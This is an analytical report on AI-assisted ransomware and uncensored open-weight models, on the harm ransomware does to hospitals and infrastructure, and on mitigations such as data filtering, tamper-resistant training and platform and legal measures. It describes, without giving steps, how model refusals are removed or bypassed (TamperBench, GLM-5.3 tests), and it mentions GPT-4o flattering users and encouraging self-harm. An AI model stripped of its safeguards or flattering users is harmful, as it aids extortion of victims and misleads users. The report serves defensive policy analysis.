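The NCSC says the agents provide "an uplift in capability" but no new capability, and that they exploit no new weaknesses. Both can be true if the gain is mainly what Murray and colleagues call volume uplift. Agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run, so an attacker can use the same methods against many more victims. The NCSC adds that the agents are noisy and easy to detect, at least for now, and that standard security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

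The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without fundamentally changing their goals. For ransomware, that would mean more extortion attempts rather than a new kind of crime. In the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), the agency's head also warned that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

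On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers had been using AI to target government, law enforcement and other critical infrastructure organisations around the world since at least October. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) reports that people still direct the attacks, and that the FBI did not name any victims or say how many incidents there had been. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) notes that the FBI also did not identify those responsible or announce any arrests.

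CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said it had responded to "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. It did not separate failed attempts from successful break-ins, an important distinction when agents make attempts so easy.

The attackers that companies have named seem more interested in spying than extortion. Microsoft says that a group aligned with the Chinese state used AI agents to try to sign in to the cloud systems of more than 2,250 organisations. In several attacks, the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. CrowdStrike, a security company, describes a campaign by a different China-based group against more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries. That group planted malware at nine of the organisations.

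Martin reports that the FBI has said criminals use the same testing program as state-backed groups. Extortionists may well be getting similar results, but the public warnings contain almost nothing about what those criminals did, whom they extorted or how much they earned.

### How many cases involved an uncensored model?

None of the extortion and ransomware cases has been shown to involve an uncensored open-weight model. These are only five well-publicised cases, one of which was not a crime, so they can't show how common such models are among criminals.

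| Case | Victims | Model | Basis for identifying the model or AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, 2025 | At least 17 organisations | Claude, closed | Anthropic's records |
| Ransomware sales, 2025 | Not identified | Claude, closed | Anthropic's records |
| PromptLock, 2025 | None | gpt-oss, ordinary open release | The program's code |
| JadePuffer, 2026 | One installation, attacked twice | Not named | Sysdig's investigation of the attacks |
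| 3AM, 2026 | Schools in Britain | Unknown | Timing and mistakes in the commands |

The NCSC's warning refers to open models, but not specifically to uncensored ones. Attackers may well be using ordinary versions, since these rarely refused hacking tasks in laboratory tests.

#### The observation problem

Public evidence about criminal use comes disproportionately from companies that host models, because nobody monitors a model that runs at home.

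Counting published cases could give a badly wrong picture of which models criminals prefer. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 criminals use a hosted model and another 100 run one at home. If the hosting company catches 30 of its customers and the police seize two home computers with a model on them, the public record will contain fifteen times as many cases for the hosted model, even though equal numbers of criminals use each.

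Defenders can still see an attack even if they can't see the model behind it. Bitdefender could see the commands that the 3AM affiliate ran, and the NCSC says that AI agents are noisy. Travis Lanham, who co-founded the security company Armadin, therefore understates what defenders can see when he says in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* that an attacker with a local model can operate "with zero visibility to any provider or defender".

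Other criminal uses leave far fewer traces. A gang can use a model to read stolen contracts, plan a negotiation, draft threats and learn about money laundering without touching the victim's network. The wording of the letter the victim receives is poor evidence of whether a model wrote it, or which one. In long scams, criminals gain victims' trust before taking their money. Saxe thinks modified open-weight models could run these scams with very little human supervision, and the victims would see only convincing messages.

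When a criminal uses resold access to a model, the company that runs the model still receives the requests and can block the account. But the account may belong to the reseller or to somebody whose password was stolen, so the company could see what the criminal did and still be unable to identify them.

Hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's refusals soon after its release in June 2026, according to Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint. Baker also told Axios that many of the AI-generated exploits and malicious programs researchers had found in use weren't very good, and that few criminals had the skill to scale up their attacks with AI as much as they wanted. He said this before GLM-5.3 and the rise in attacks that the NCSC reported in the autumn, so his assessment may be out of date.

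### Nathan Lambert's argument about GLM-5.3

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in an October 2026 essay, *The cyber risk discourse is broken*, that critics of open-weight models had exaggerated the danger. He used GLM-5.3 as a test case, writing that by all measures it had reached the level of skill that made people afraid of Claude Mythos Preview. Anyone had been able to download GLM-5.3 for more than a month, yet he saw "little public evidence that much has changed".

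Lambert went further and argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. In Lambert's view, attacks would have increased, but the increase would have looked like existing trends speeding up rather than a sudden jump in risk.

Blanco reports that the essay also attributes most publicly documented AI-assisted attacks to closed models. Anthropic's two cases both involved closed models. But hosted models would probably account for most documented cases even if criminals used open ones just as often, so this is weak evidence that open models are less dangerous.

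#### Was a month long enough?

Attacks often take longer than a month to become public. The 3AM affiliate was active in the schools' network on 13 September, and Bitdefender published its findings 51 days later. In another case, the FBI traced malicious use of an AI attack program back to at least August but did not issue its first alert until 13 November. If somebody had used GLM-5.3 to attack a school soon after its release, the investigation might well not have been published yet when Lambert wrote. Even a published investigation might not have identified the model.

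Official assessments changed quickly too. On 22 September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software companies were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The rise may therefore have begun while observers were still reasonably reporting that they hadn't seen one.

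That doesn't mean GLM-5.3 caused it. The NCSC did not single out the model, attackers could also buy access to closed models, and the most widely reported attack program had already come out in July. GLM-5.3 also can't explain much of the record number of ransomware claims from July to September, because its weights were available for only the last part of that period.

#### Which predictions does the argument count against?

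If criminals had used GLM-5.3 to shut down banks or power grids across a country, the public would have noticed the damage long before anyone identified the model. Lambert's argument therefore has some force against predictions of such disasters. It has much less force against a prediction that an open model would help gangs extort a few hundred more companies, because those cases could easily go unnoticed in totals that are already rising and unreliable.

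*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) gives examples of the warnings that prompted the argument. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, had said it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos Preview fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic had written that the fallout from the spread of such capabilities "could be severe". It is hard to imagine what would disprove Anthropic's claim, whereas a prediction of disaster like Wiblin's can fail fairly clearly.

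That second essay appeared on 30 October, after a surge in disclosures of serious software flaws, which people had begun to call "Black October". Lambert largely stood by the original argument but was "nervous about it", and acknowledged not being a cybersecurity expert. Lambert no longer thought "fine" was quite the right word for a period in which companies would have to spend a lot to secure their software.

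Lambert also argued that finding a flaw is only one step towards causing harm. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox. A criminal would still have to attract visitors and turn the stolen files into money.

According to Blanco, Lambert expects it to take years to find out who is right. A leak like those from Conti and LockBit, but from a gang that used an uncensored model, would be much better evidence than another month without a public attribution. So would a seized computer with the model's conversations still on it.

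## Why are hospitals and critical infrastructure at particular risk?

A few dozen extra ransomware attacks a year would barely change the national totals, but they could do serious harm if the victims were hospitals. Staff who cannot see test results or order scans may treat patients too late or incorrectly. Outages can also be dangerous in critical infrastructure, meaning services such as energy, water and transport that everyone depends on.

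### What makes these victims vulnerable

The need to recover quickly puts the most pressure on a hospital to pay. A company that can restore its files from backups in two weeks may decide to wait, but a hospital with equally good backups must treat patients during those two weeks, so it may pay in the hope of recovering faster. *Hacked to Pieces*, a working paper by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay on ransomware in American hospitals, describes a 2022 attack on a large hospital chain. Emergency nurses at one of its hospitals reportedly called 911 for help because they had more patients than they could care for.

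Medical records make double extortion especially effective. A bank can replace a stolen card, but a patient can't replace a diagnosis.

Old equipment makes a break-in easier and probably slows recovery, which prolongs the pressure to pay. Hospitals may not update their older software often enough, according to McGlave and colleagues, and attackers look for known flaws in widely used programs.

Hospitals also have to divide limited money between security and patient care. Most American hospitals have profit margins in the low single digits. McGlave and colleagues estimate that an attack costs the average hospital 0.5% to 1% of its annual revenue, not counting investigators and lawyers. A hospital with a 2% margin would lose a quarter to a half of its annual profit, so paying a ransom might look cheaper than a longer outage. But a poor hospital can't pay a large ransom, so a small security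 budget makes it easier to attack but not a more profitable target.

An attack on a shared supplier, such as a laboratory or payment company, can disrupt hundreds of clinics, none of which can repair the supplier's computers. They all press the supplier to restore service, and it may have far more money for a ransom than any single hospital.

It's less clear how often gangs single out hospitals. Affiliates usually buy whatever access is for sale, and a gang that claimed an attack on a New Mexico hospital in 2026 said it hadn't known that the computers were used to treat patients, though criminals have an obvious reason to say this. But McGlave and colleagues cite documents obtained by journalists and police that show large ransomware groups deliberately targeting healthcare during the COVID-19 pandemic.

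### What happens to patients

McGlave and colleagues linked a database of ransomware attacks to claims from Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. The database contains 374 attacks on healthcare providers from 2016 to 2021, and 74 of them affected a total of 163 hospitals. These attacks all predate ChatGPT, so the study measures the harm ransomware does without help from today's language models.

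The researchers followed the hospitals for about five weeks before and after each attack. They compared them with other hospitals in the same state, excluding close neighbours that might have taken in the attacked hospitals' patients, and separately with hospitals that were attacked later. No hospital characteristic consistently predicted when an attack would happen. If the timing was close to random, the attacks probably caused the changes that followed.

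In the first week of an attack, the number of patients fell by 17% to 25%, depending on the department, and took two to three weeks to recover. Hospitals received 26% fewer emergency patients by ambulance, and their outpatient revenue from imaging fell by 44%. Neighbouring hospitals absorbed nearly all the displaced emergency patients, with no detectable rise in deaths. Only about 4% of US hospitals suffered an attack during the six years studied, but the attacks affected about one in four local hospital markets.

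Deaths are harder to compare, because a hospital under attack may send some of its sickest patients elsewhere. The researchers therefore focused on patients who were already in hospital when the attack began. They compared these patients' death rate with that of patients who had left in the previous five weeks, and made the same comparison at hospitals that were not under attack. Patients in hospital on any given day tend to be sicker than those who have already left, so the researchers used the other hospitals to estimate how much of the gap in deaths comes from that difference. They attribute the rest to the attack.

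The ranges in the table cover both sets of comparison hospitals.

| Patients | Extra deaths in hospital per 100 patients | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|
| All those already in hospital | 0.8–1.2 | 21–36% |
| Those already in hospital during the 31 most disruptive attacks | 1.3–1.9 | 36–55% |
| Black patients already in hospital | 2.2–2.3 | 62–73% |
| Those admitted in the first week of an attack | 0.4–0.5 | 13–15% |

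During a ransomware attack, about four in 100 hospitalised Medicare patients die, compared with about three in 100 normally (SecureWorld, 2024).

The lower estimate for all patients is not quite statistically significant. If attacks had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time. The published version of the study, by Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), gives an increase of 34% to 38%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). That is close to the working paper's higher estimate.

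The working paper found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge, or in readmissions. Some patients who died in hospital may have been so ill that they would have died soon anyway, or the 30-day measure may be too noisy to show the effect. Still, deaths rose most during the attacks that disrupted care most, as one would expect if the disruption was killing people. The percentages come from Medicare patients and may not apply to children or younger adults.

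### Attacks on shared suppliers

#### Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, handles payments and pharmacy claims for much of American medicine. It detected a ransomware attack on 21 February 2024, HIPAA Journal reports. The attackers had stolen or bought a password for a remote-access system, and the account did not require a second proof of identity, according to Senate testimony described by Krebs on Security (2024). They spent nine days moving through the network and copying data before locking the files, SecurityWeek reports. The attack affected thousands of pharmacies and healthcare providers.

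UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom. Its chief executive, Andrew Witty, told lawmakers that paying was one of the hardest decisions he had ever made (Medical Economics, 2024). An affiliate of the gang kept a copy of the data anyway and took it to another gang, which began its own extortion campaign in April.

By the final estimate, the breach affected 192.7 million people, though HIPAA Journal notes the company may have counted some of them twice. Most systems were working again by late April 2024. But doctors' practices were still dealing with financial and legal effects in June 2026, according to AAFP's *Change Healthcare cyberattack and outage* (2024), a regularly updated notice from an association of family doctors. There is no known AI involvement in the attack.

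#### Synnovis

Synnovis runs laboratories for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. A gang called Qilin attacked it with ransomware on 3 June 2024. NHS England's *Synnovis Ransomware Cyber-Attack* lists five NHS trusts, a community health provider and primary care in six boroughs among the services affected.

The two worst-hit trusts cancelled more than 10,000 appointments, according to BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* (2025). The attack also affected hospitals that didn't depend on Synnovis. Medical staff had trouble matching blood and used universal donor types instead, so stocks fell across England. Several hospitals came close to limiting transfusions to their most critical patients, according to The Record's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient’s death, says Britain’s NHS* (2025).

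The BBC also cites the Health Service Journal, a trade publication, which counted nearly 600 incidents linked to the attack. Patient care suffered in 170 of them. One case involved severe harm and 14 involved moderate harm.

In June 2025, King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust said one patient had died unexpectedly during the attack. Its investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack. Claims Journal (2025) calls this the first known case in which health officials publicly confirmed that a cyberattack had caused or contributed to a death. The trust did not say the patient would have survived with a faster result.

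Finding that link took a detailed review of one person's care, and the public learned of it a year after the attack. Other such deaths could easily go unrecorded, so the Medicare study is especially useful because it can detect a rise in deaths even when nobody can say which patients died because of an attack.

The gang also published test results that identified patients with cancer or symptoms of sexually transmitted infections. The data theft affected more than 900,000 people, according to The Record. Two years after the attack, another NHS trust confirmed that its patients were among those affected (Scroxton, 2026, *Scale of Synnovis breach widens as Essex NHS Trust comes forward*). There is no known AI involvement in this case either.

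### The University of New Mexico outage

Staff at the University of New Mexico's health system noticed a cyberattack at about 11 a.m. on 26 October 2026. They sent ambulances to other hospitals from 12:30 to 2:30 p.m., according to *Hacker Group Claims UNM Hospital Cyberattack, Then Apologizes and Offers Patients $2,500* (Torpey, 2026). They also cancelled dozens of outpatient operations and appointments.

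The system runs New Mexico's only Level I trauma centre, so the diversion left the state without an emergency department able to treat the most serious injuries, according to ABC News' *Cybersecurity issue forces New Mexico hospital to divert patients and close clinics* (2026). The system receives about 100,000 emergency visits a year, or roughly 23 every two hours on average.

Critical systems were back online by the following afternoon, and the university says it paid no ransom. A new gang claimed to have compromised 36,000 machines. Officials said the attack reached only end-user devices, not the core servers, according to EMS1's *N.M. hospital denies ransom payment after cyberattack diverts ambulances* (2026). If so, that may explain the quick recovery.

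The gang then apologised and offered free decryption keys, but kept the stolen data. Greig (2026), in *University of New Mexico restores hospital systems, urges no contact with hackers*, reports that the gang offered to destroy people's personal information if they paid $2,500. According to Torpey's headline, the gang made this offer to patients. The university told people not to respond.

This case was mild compared with an attack earlier in 2026 that severely limited work at Mississippi's only children's hospital and only Level I trauma centre and caused weeks of disruption, according to Greig's *University of New Mexico hospital diverts ambulances after cyberattack* (2026).

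There is no known AI involvement in the New Mexico attack. But the FBI was still examining the evidence in late October.

### A fuel pipeline

In May 2021, ransomware infected the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carried nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, and it stayed closed for about five days. Drivers queued for petrol, and some filling stations ran out. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, of which the US Justice Department later recovered about $2.3 million.

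The company's chief executive told the Senate that the attackers got in through an old remote-access account that needed only a password. They did not need to control any pumps or valves to stop the fuel. An attacker who can disrupt an ordinary office network may therefore be able to interrupt a physical service without specialist knowledge of industrial equipment. The attack came 18 months before ChatGPT's release, and AI is not known to have been involved.

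### The argument that uncensored models raise the risk

None of these attacks is known to have involved AI, so they show how much harm ransomware can do but not how much uncensored models would add. The argument that such models endanger hospitals has three premises: more people can attempt attacks, each attempt costs less, and no refusal or ban protects a sensitive target.

#### More people can attempt attacks

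The evidence for this is mixed. The ransomware seller that Anthropic caught may have depended on Claude, but neither RAND's earlier trial nor Hughes and colleagues' study of criminal forums found significant evidence of uplift. Both studies predate the strongest open models of 2026.

The NCSC has reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks, but the same criminals could be making more attempts, or using AI for attacks they would have made anyway.

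#### Attempts cost less

This premise has better support. Martin reports that the NCSC says AI is reducing attackers' costs, partly because cheap open models are available. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes attackers using AI to streamline several stages of a break-in, from studying the target to copying its data.

But capable agents offer these savings whether or not they are uncensored, since ordinary open models rarely refused hacking tasks in tests. Removing refusals would probably save attackers more on writing extortion letters than on hacking.

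#### No refusal or ban protects a sensitive target

An uncensored model running on a private computer has no safeguards, almost by definition. Nobody has measured how much protection hospitals lose as a result. Even Claude's safeguards did not prevent the extortion of healthcare providers in 2025.

A model also can't refuse to attack a hospital if nothing in its input identifies the target as one. At first, an agent may have little more than network addresses and machine names. It might detect patient files later, when refusing would be too late to prevent the break-in but could still hinder the extortion. Some of the protection lost with an uncensored model was therefore never very strong, particularly early in an attack.

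#### An illustrative calculation

Even if all three premises are true, the number of successful attacks also depends on how often attempts succeed. The figures below are invented to illustrate this.

| Scenario | Attempts | Success rate | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| 30% more attempts | 1,300 | 1% | 13 |
| 30% more attempts, half the success rate | 1,300 | 0.5% | 6.5 |

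The half attack in the last row makes sense as an average over several years. With 1,300 attempts, defenders would need to stop nearly a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded to keep successful attacks at 10, which would lower the success rate to about 0.77%.

The result also depends on who makes the extra attempts. If beginners make all 300 and succeed only 0.2% of the time, the total number of successful attacks rises from 10 to 10.6. If AI also helps experienced criminals and the success rate for all 1,300 attempts rises to 1.5%, the total is 19.5. Nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth for hospitals.

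Successful attacks also vary in how much harm they do. An attack that stops a shared laboratory could do more damage than ten that each close a small clinic for an afternoon.

### Were these victims already easy to attack?

Many attacks succeed through basic weaknesses that criminals exploited long before language models existed. At both Change Healthcare and Colonial Pipeline, the attackers used a remote-access account protected only by a password. McGlave and colleagues describe deceptive emails and known software flaws as the typical ways attackers get in. If these weaknesses are the main problem, they endanger hospitals even without language models, and fixing them would make a hospital much safer whatever model an attacker uses.

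The NCSC expects more attacks. Its head, Richard Horne, warned in November 2026 that the risk was growing because attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a much larger scale, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The NCSC partly blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed.

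These weaknesses are old, which is good evidence that attackers don't need AI, but AI may still help them. A hospital with a badly protected account may have escaped attack so far because nobody had the time to find it. Cheap agents that can search thousands of networks would make that account more likely to be found.

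## What can reduce the harm once a model is public?

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that the model flattered users and encouraged self-harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the company could not have done the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month. Developers therefore have their best chance to reduce the harm before they release a model. After that, reducing it is mostly up to lawmakers, police, websites that host copies and the organisations that criminals might attack.

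### What developers can do before release

#### Filtering the training data

Refusal training teaches a model to decline dangerous requests, but it leaves the information needed to answer them in the model. Developers can instead remove text about a dangerous subject from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Anyone who then removed the model's refusals would get little information about that subject.

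In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering the training data, with certain biology topics as a stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. They used a keyword search to find suspicious documents, about 8% of the main training set, and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the rest. These models matched an unfiltered one on general tests but knew much less about the removed subject. They also withstood more than ten times as much retraining on that subject as models protected by the best methods that developers apply after the main training.

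Filtering may work even better in larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge from models with up to 1.8 billion parameters while trying to preserve their knowledge of biology. They did this by filtering individual words and word fragments out of the training data. An unfiltered model would need only about 1/7,000 of the computing used to train their largest filtered model to predict medical text equally well. When they filtered out whole documents instead, the figure was about 1/30. But GLM-5.2 is more than 400 times the size of their largest model, and nobody has shown that filtering keeps working better up to that size.

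Filtering training data is much less suited to financial crime than to biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as a willingness to comply with harmful requests. A model can learn to write a threatening letter from novels, news reports and ordinary business correspondence, and no developer would remove all of those. Laundering methods are more specialised, so a filter might remove some of that knowledge, but it would also make the model less useful to bank compliance staff.

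Hacking is the hardest case, because finding a flaw in order to fix it takes much the same knowledge as finding one to exploit. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also notes that customers pay for strong coding skills, which criminals can misuse.

A filtered model can also use information that somebody gives it. The models in *Deep Ignorance* could answer questions about the subject removed from their training data when given a relevant text. An agent with web search could look up much of what a filter had removed, at least for crimes that security companies and police forces describe publicly.

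Data filtering can also fail to do what it is meant to do. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which one version was ineffective for gpt-oss. They add that developers often don't publish how much data they removed, which makes it hard to explain why only some attempts work.

*Position* (2026), a paper on the misuse of safety methods, raises the separate objection that a government or company could use the same filters to suppress information it dislikes. Few organisations can afford to retrain a large model from scratch, but those that can also have the most power to censor. The objection is stronger against filtering politics or history than against filtering biological weapons. It would apply to filtering crime if a developer defined that subject so broadly that the model could no longer explain to potential victims how fraud works.

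#### Making safeguards harder to remove

Developers can also try to build refusals that survive changes to the weights. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had defences of this kind. They removed the safeguards from every one of them while preserving most of its general ability. The five defended models were all versions of one small Llama model, so a defence built into a much larger model might do better, but the results don't suggest that any current method is close to reliable.

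Inventors of these defences tend to report better results than outsiders can reproduce. According to Casper and colleagues, papers often describe resistance to harmful retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, while independent testers have overcome the best defences with several hundred steps of retraining. Defences that last longer usually damage the model's general knowledge or fluency.

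A defence can be useful without being perfect. If removing refusals took a month of expert work instead of an afternoon, fewer people would do it. But one expert can upload the result for everyone, so a month's delay may protect the public for only about a month. This is a serious weakness of any safeguard that relies on effort alone. Filtering has a similar limit, although anyone who wants to restore the knowledge also needs good training material. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of more than $200,000 for the biology and other test materials they drew on, but material about ordinary crime is much easier to find.

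*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review, calls the real-world efficacy of these methods "a key evidence gap". More developers could help fill it by testing modified versions of their own models before release. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which argues for a middle path between fully open and fully closed models, treats such work as part of a developer's responsibility when publishing weights.

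#### Delaying the release

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks. During the delay, it gave selected security partners access and said it would test and strengthen the model's safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, to Wagner's knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously justified a delayed open release on safety grounds.

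The delay seems to have done little to improve the safeguards. Z.ai described three kinds of protection: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training is in the weights, and Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified or used the model after release, Axios reports. In September, Anthropic found that simple techniques still got past the safeguards most of the time. Stokel-Walker reports that in separate tests, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request once researchers had removed its restrictions.

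Z.ai's licence doesn't add much protection either. The licence requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model to others as a service, according to IT Home, a Chinese technology news site. Extortion gangs would be unlikely to comply even if the requirement covered them.

A delay does more good when defenders use it to fix software. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or highly serious. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview for longer, and Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders it chose found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. UK AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, which suggests roughly how much time defenders can gain this way.

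Two weeks is very little by comparison. A software company needs time to write and test a fix, and a hospital may need much longer to install it, especially on equipment that it can't switch off. A delay does nothing to protect people against more persuasive extortion letters, because no software update can stop those.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws. Casper and colleagues describe a compromise in which the developer keeps part of a model on its own servers during a trial period. Users could run the rest themselves, but the developer could still watch for misuse and cut off access. The model would be slower, and users might reconstruct the missing part, so the researchers see this as a temporary step before a full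 release.

### What hosting platforms can do

Hugging Face bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that generates malicious code, according to a copy of its policy kept by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to platforms' rules. An uncensored model doesn't clearly break these rules. It may be able to write malicious code, but so can many ordinary models, and whoever removed its refusals may have done so for another purpose, such as writing fiction.

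Hugging Face's enforcement has been uneven. Stokel-Walker reports that in early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a modified version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Other uncensored models from the same account stayed up, including another version of GLM-5.3 that users could download only after accepting conditions. Models by other people that were openly marketed for attacks also stayed up. The creators of one said they had tested its ability to produce working ransomware. The company did not answer questions about why it removed one model and not the others.

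The removals might reflect complaints, limited staff or a judgement about each model's description. GitHub publishes a fuller account of how it judges AI tools that people could use to make abusive images or other banned media. *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* lists a project's settings, marketing, instructions and outside links among the factors GitHub considers. Considering such context would let a platform treat a security researcher's model differently from one sold as a ransomware writer. But a rule that relies heavily on marketing is easy to satisfy, since the uploader can change the description without changing the weights.

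Platforms could also compare models' weights. Casper and colleagues describe methods for tracing a model's ancestry from its weights, without relying on its name or description. These could help a platform find renamed copies of a model it had already removed. The platform couldn't use them to learn what a new model was for, and checking millions of models would take a lot of computing.

The main objection to removing models is that copies survive on other accounts, other websites and private computers. People can move them quickly, as a case involving image models shows. After pressure from payment processors, Civitai, another website for sharing models, announced in May 2025 that it would ban models made to imitate real people. Users organised to save the models and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI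 Models of Real People*. The advance notice probably helped by giving them time to make copies.

Removal can still deter beginners. Three accounts made about half of the compressed copies that 10a Labs counted, so a platform could make uncensored models noticeably less convenient by acting against a few accounts. It would have to act soon after each upload to have much effect, and security researchers would lose some models they use lawfully. Requiring users to identify themselves before downloading the most capable uncensored models would harm research less than a ban. It would also leave a record for the police, though a criminal could use a false name or get the file from somebody else.

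### What the law can do

#### Duties for developers

The EU AI Act excuses developers of free and open-source models from some of the documentation it requires from others. The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation because of its capabilities. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers lists cyberattacks among the risks to assess.

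The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can fine developers and require them to restrict a model's availability on the European market, withdraw the model or recall it. A recall would stop the developer from supplying the model, but would not delete the copies on users' computers.

The Act is also poorly suited to regulating people who modify models. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who changes a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the person who uploads an uncensored version will usually have none of the original developer's duties, such as considering how people might misuse the model.

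American policy has been more favourable to open models. In 2024, a US Commerce Department agency recommended monitoring open models for risks rather than restricting them, and the Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 encouraged developers to publish weights. According to Axios, by August 2026 the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models as they caught up with closed ones. *Red Lines*, a think-tank report published in June 2026, calls advanced Chinese AI systems "a serious and growing threat to U.S. national security" and counts at least seven Chinese developers that release such systems with open weights.

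California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. It covers open and closed models. But it defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Most ransomware attacks fall far below that, even if their combined harm over a year does not.

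Britain had no general AI law at the end of 2025. Its government had promised to regulate developers of the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, focused instead on organisations that might be attacked. The bill would let regulators set security duties for critical suppliers, such as companies that run laboratory tests for the NHS. These duties might have covered a company like Synnovis, and would apply regardless of how attackers got in.

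The strongest objection to national rules for developers is that the best open models come from China. The EU or the United States can restrict a Chinese model's sale to local businesses, but a criminal in a third country can ignore those restrictions. Rules on release would work much better if China adopted similar ones. Z.ai's voluntary two-week delay is modest evidence that Chinese developers take the problem seriously, although it is much weaker than a binding rule.

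#### Punishing misuse

Breaking into computers, extorting money and laundering it are already crimes in most countries, and a prosecutor doesn't have to show which model the defendant used. ConductAtlas notes that the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Britain's Computer Misuse Act are also relevant to malicious code. The British law makes it an offence to supply a tool believing that someone is likely to use it for a computer crime. That offence could apply to someone who advertises a model for ransomware, but it would be much harder to apply to someone who uploads a general-purpose model with its refusals removed.

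Lawmakers could make it an offence to distribute uncensored models. The law would have to distinguish these models from those whose developers never trained them to refuse, and from those that security companies modify for their own work. Basing the offence on intent would be fairer, but intent is harder to prove than how often a model refuses. An offence based on refusal rates, however, would cover many people who publish models for fiction or research.

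Punishment also depends on catching someone, and many ransomware criminals work from countries that won't extradite them. New offences wouldn't solve that problem, but they might deter well-known developers and uploaders who use their real names and live in countries with effective police. That could reduce the supply of convenient, well-made versions.

### What hospitals and other targets can do

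Ordinary defences work whichever model an attacker uses because they block steps the attack needs. If a hospital has fixed a flaw, neither a person nor an AI agent can exploit it. Ransomware can't lock a backup it can't reach, whether a person or a model wrote the code. The NCSC thinks standard practice would prevent nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it has seen, which is good evidence that these defences still work, at least against the attacks of 2026.

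#### Patching and separating networks

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 shows how much harm a missing update can cause. It disrupted about a third of NHS trusts in England, although Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it exploited two months earlier. Britain's National Audit Office found that every infected NHS organisation had been running unpatched or unsupported Windows systems.

Patching quickly is hard. A hospital has to check that an update won't stop a scanner from working, and the maker of an old device may no longer release updates. Models that can turn a published fix into a working exploit could also leave less time to patch before an attack. A security vendor quoted in SecureWorld's *Alert* argues that networked cameras, door controls and heating systems are at greatest risk, because owners often don't know what they have and seldom update it. Vendors have an interest in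 saying so, but it is hard for owners to patch devices they don't know they have.

An organisation that can't update a device can separate it from the rest of the network, which limits how far an intruder can get after breaking in. Separation might have kept the 3AM attack from spreading between schools. Careful separation is more valuable against an AI agent, which may find gaps between networks faster than a person would. A well-built barrier also forces the agent to make more attempts to cross it, and each attempt gives defenders another chance to notice.

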